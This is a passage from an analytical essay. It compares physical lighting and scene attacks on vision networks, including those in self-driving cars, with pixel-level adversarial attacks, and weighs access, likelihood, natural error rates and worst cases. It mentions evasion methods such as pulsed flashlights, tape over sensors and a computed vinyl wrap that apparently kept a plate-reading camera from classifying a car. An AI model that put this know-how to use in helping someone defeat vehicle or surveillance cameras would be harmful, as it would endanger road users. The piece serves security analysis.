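| As in the first row, but the lighting attack also suffers losses in the camera and the system | 0.10% | 0.09% |

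The lighting attack is the greater threat only if access to the light is more than about seven times as common as access to the pixels, because 99.57 divided by 14.16 is 7.03. The ratio is 3.4 for AlexNet and 29 for attacks on material against ResNet-34.

The last row assumes that half of the successful lighting attacks survive the camera and that the rest of the system cuts success to 13% of its former level, the ratio of 6.67% to 51.6% in the tests on commercial cars. It applies neither loss to the pixel attack, because an intruder who alters the data behind the camera can adjust every frame. With these losses, the results for the two attacks are almost equal.

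Whether an attacker can change the pixels depends mostly on who takes the picture. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists cases in which attackers supply their own images, such as spammers who put an advertisement into a picture and users who try to get banned pictures past a social network's filter. These attackers can change every pixel, so anything they could do with a lamp they can do better with an image editor.

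A car's camera is different, because an attacker has to break into the car's electronics before changing any pixels. Someone who has done that can replace the whole picture or freeze the video, and hardly needs a faint pattern that fools the network. So the access premise is true of cars, but the alternative to a lighting attack is an ordinary break-in, which is dangerous whether or not the network is robust.

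Access to the scene is also easier for some attacks than for others. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack that requires someone to stick a special tape over the car's camera or laser scanner. *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack that works from a distance, using a strong flashlight programmed to pulse rapidly to spoil the pictures of cameras that combine several exposures into one.

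The example also assumes that both attackers know the network's internals. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, found that research often assumes access to information that attackers rarely have. An intruder inside the car's computer could perhaps copy the network, but somebody at the roadside with a lamp would have to attack without a copy, which would lower the lighting attack's figure further. However, the 14.16% comes from attacks that had to stay almost invisible, and a roadside attack would not have to.

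### How likely is a deliberate attack?

The two arguments are partly about different things, because "threat" can mean how likely a deliberate attack is, how often ordinary scenes cause the same mistake, or how bad the worst case would be.

Gilmer and colleagues judge how likely an attack is by asking what an attacker would want. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Both methods work in any weather and from every angle, and neither takes any knowledge of machine learning. They also looked for a real product that somebody would have reason to attack and where the altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling case.

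Their argument is usually read as a criticism of research on tiny pixel changes, but it applies almost as well to computed changes of light. A person who can stand beside a sign and hold a piece of cardboard at the right angle can also cover the sign with it. A shadow, however, leaves no damage and is easy to deny, and Gilmer and colleagues grant that an attacker may value deniability or the extra time before somebody discovers the attack. Those advantages matter to a patient attacker with a particular target, but probably not to a vandal.

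The record of actual attacks is thin, but it supports the same conclusion. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial examples. They then looked at about 9,000 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the fraudsters had used tricks known for decades. Despite the title, the researchers conclude in their talk that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

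*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented attacks that others had described as real. Academics carried out some of them without malice, even against working products, and it is unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of intruders using gradients. It considers it more practical to make changes that require no knowledge of the model.

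These findings count against computed attacks of every kind, including computed lighting, but they have little bearing on crude attacks on the scene. A person who shines a flashlight at a sign until passing cars misread it is using the kind of simple tactic that Apruzzese and colleagues expect. In the rotation experiments described earlier, a handful of guesses often worked as well as using a gradient.

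Incident records would also tend to miss these attacks. If a car misreads a sign in strange light, investigators may have no way to tell whether somebody put the light there, and they will probably record it as an ordinary failure. They can at least compare an altered image file with the original.

Some people do have a motive, such as avoiding cameras. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reports a public test at Def Con, a hacking conference, in August 2026. The security researcher Bill Swearingen had covered a small car in a loud computer-generated pattern, chosen after about 31 million trials. A Flock camera, a commercial system that reads number plates and identifies vehicles, recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as a car.

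This was a single test of a patterned vinyl wrap, and it didn't change light or shape. Still, it shows that attackers have more access when they own the object. They can change all of it, take their time, and not care who notices. They also need to search for a pattern only once, because others could print the same one.

### How often do ordinary scenes cause the same mistake?

Madan and colleagues consider errors within the training distribution especially worrying because nobody has to add anything to the picture to cause them. The standard ResNet-18's ordinary error rate of 25% estimates how often it fails when nobody interferes, at least when cameras and lamps are placed as randomly as in their study. That rate is easy to confuse with the 71% of cases in which moving the camera led to a mistake, which is the success rate of someone looking for failures.

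A high success rate for the search is compatible with very few natural failures. If a share $q$ of the scenes near the starting point cause a mistake, $n$ random tries find at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With 100 tries, the search succeeds 71% of the time even if only 1.2% of nearby scenes cause a mistake. A search that learns from its earlier tries, as theirs did, could succeed as often even if fewer scenes caused a mistake.

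Gilmer et al. (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that mistakes on attacked images and mistakes on ordinary disturbed images are two forms of the same phenomenon, and that work on either should help with the other. How close the two are depends heavily on the number of dimensions.

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and a random disturbance is twice as large as the smallest change that would fool the network. The disturbance crosses the boundary if its component in the direction of that change is at least half its length. In the six dimensions of an object's position and orientation, about one random disturbance in eight crosses. In the 27 dimensions that describe most of the light on a matte object, about one in 300 does. In the 602,112 dimensions of a picture's colour values, the chance is practically zero.

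Having few dimensions therefore weakens an attack through the scene, but it also makes the mistakes the attack finds more likely to occur by accident. Turning an object exposes mistakes that careless handling might also cause, whereas chance would never produce the mistakes a pixel attacker finds. The calculation is only a rough guide, since boundaries curve and a large rotation changes the picture in ways that a flat boundary cannot represent. It also doesn't measure the size of the smallest harmful change, which for a robust network may be larger than anything that normally happens.

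Some weaknesses cause the same errors with or without an attacker. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), repeated patterns such as black-and-white stripes can make a system misjudge an object's distance from the camera. An attacker can adjust the stripes, but repeated patterns are also common in ordinary surroundings. Parker (2026), in *Not a Software Bug or Hack*, describes a similar problem with thermal cameras, where a heat source can hide a pedestrian or create a false obstacle, whether or not somebody placed it there. Neither account gives a rate for these errors on ordinary streets, the number a carmaker would most need.

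Ordinary light can cause more mistakes than attackers do, even if it rarely causes one. If cars read a million signs and ordinary light causes one mistake per 1,000 signs, that makes 1,000 mistakes. If attackers relight 100 of those signs and succeed at the 14% rate, they add 14. These numbers are again invented, and the totals don't measure harm. Many of the ordinary mistakes would involve signs that hardly matter, whereas an attacker would choose a dangerous junction.

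### How bad is the worst case?

The best evidence on this question is the success rate in experiments where the attacker has full knowledge of the network and searches for the most harmful change within a set limit. A low rate is reassuring only if the search was good, which is doubtful for the early lighting attacks.

The worst case also depends on how many pictures one attacker can affect. A lamp affects only the cameras that pass it, but an intruder who broke into a whole fleet's software could alter the pictures in every car at once. The worst pixel attack on cars would therefore be far worse than the worst lighting attack, even if it is much less likely. Much of that harm would come from the break-in, because the intruder could also interfere with the pictures in cruder ways.

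A wrong label is also a poor measure of harm. The driving simulations are more informative because they count missed stops and collisions, and they found rates of both zero and 100%, depending on the sticker and the speed. None of the studies discussed here tested how a complete vehicle behaves when a change of light alone causes a mistake.

### Three meanings of "plausible"

Zeng and colleagues argue that scene changes are a more serious concern than pixel changes because they are more physically plausible. "Physically plausible" can mean that someone could make the change in the real world, that it is likely to occur, or that nobody would notice it.

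| Change | Can somebody build it? | Does it occur by itself? | Would a passer-by notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computed pixel pattern of about one brightness level | Easily in a file; on a print, the camera may lose it | No | No |
| A cap turned by half a degree, with small matching changes of colour and light | With precise equipment | Small turns do, this exact combination hardly ever | No |
| A sharp shadow across a speed limit sign | With cardboard and sunlight | Shadows do, harmful ones at an unknown rate | Yes, but without suspicion |
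| A car in a loud computed wrap | Yes | No | Yes |

Zeng and colleagues have the first meaning in mind when they explain how their Blender attacks could happen. They write that, in theory, a finely controlled robot could carry them out. This shows that the change is physically possible, but it does not distinguish changes of scene from patterns computed on pixels, because people can print or paint those patterns too. A determined attacker might manage such a change, but the robot example is not evidence about whether anybody will.

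If "plausible" means likely to occur, the danger does not depend on attackers. The appropriate response would be to test the network on many ordinary scenes and train it on those where it fails. An attack that succeeds by setting fourteen parameters to several decimal places is weak evidence of this danger. Random lights or rotations that do nearly as much damage as those found by a search, or a high error rate on unaltered pictures, would be much stronger evidence.

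Researchers disagree most openly about the third meaning. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, call imperceptibility crucial for practical attacks that must remain unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish a change that nobody can see from an input that merely arouses no suspicion, and find realistic uses for the latter. Unlike a pixel pattern, which can be invisible, a shadow is visible to everyone, but it arouses no suspicion, and an attacker beside a road would usually need nothing more.

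Some changes to a scene fail to meet even the looser standard. Some of the reshaped objects and relit photographs described earlier received only middling ratings for realism. Changes that don't arouse suspicion also don't always last. A harmful shadow, for example, soon shifts out of position as the sun moves.
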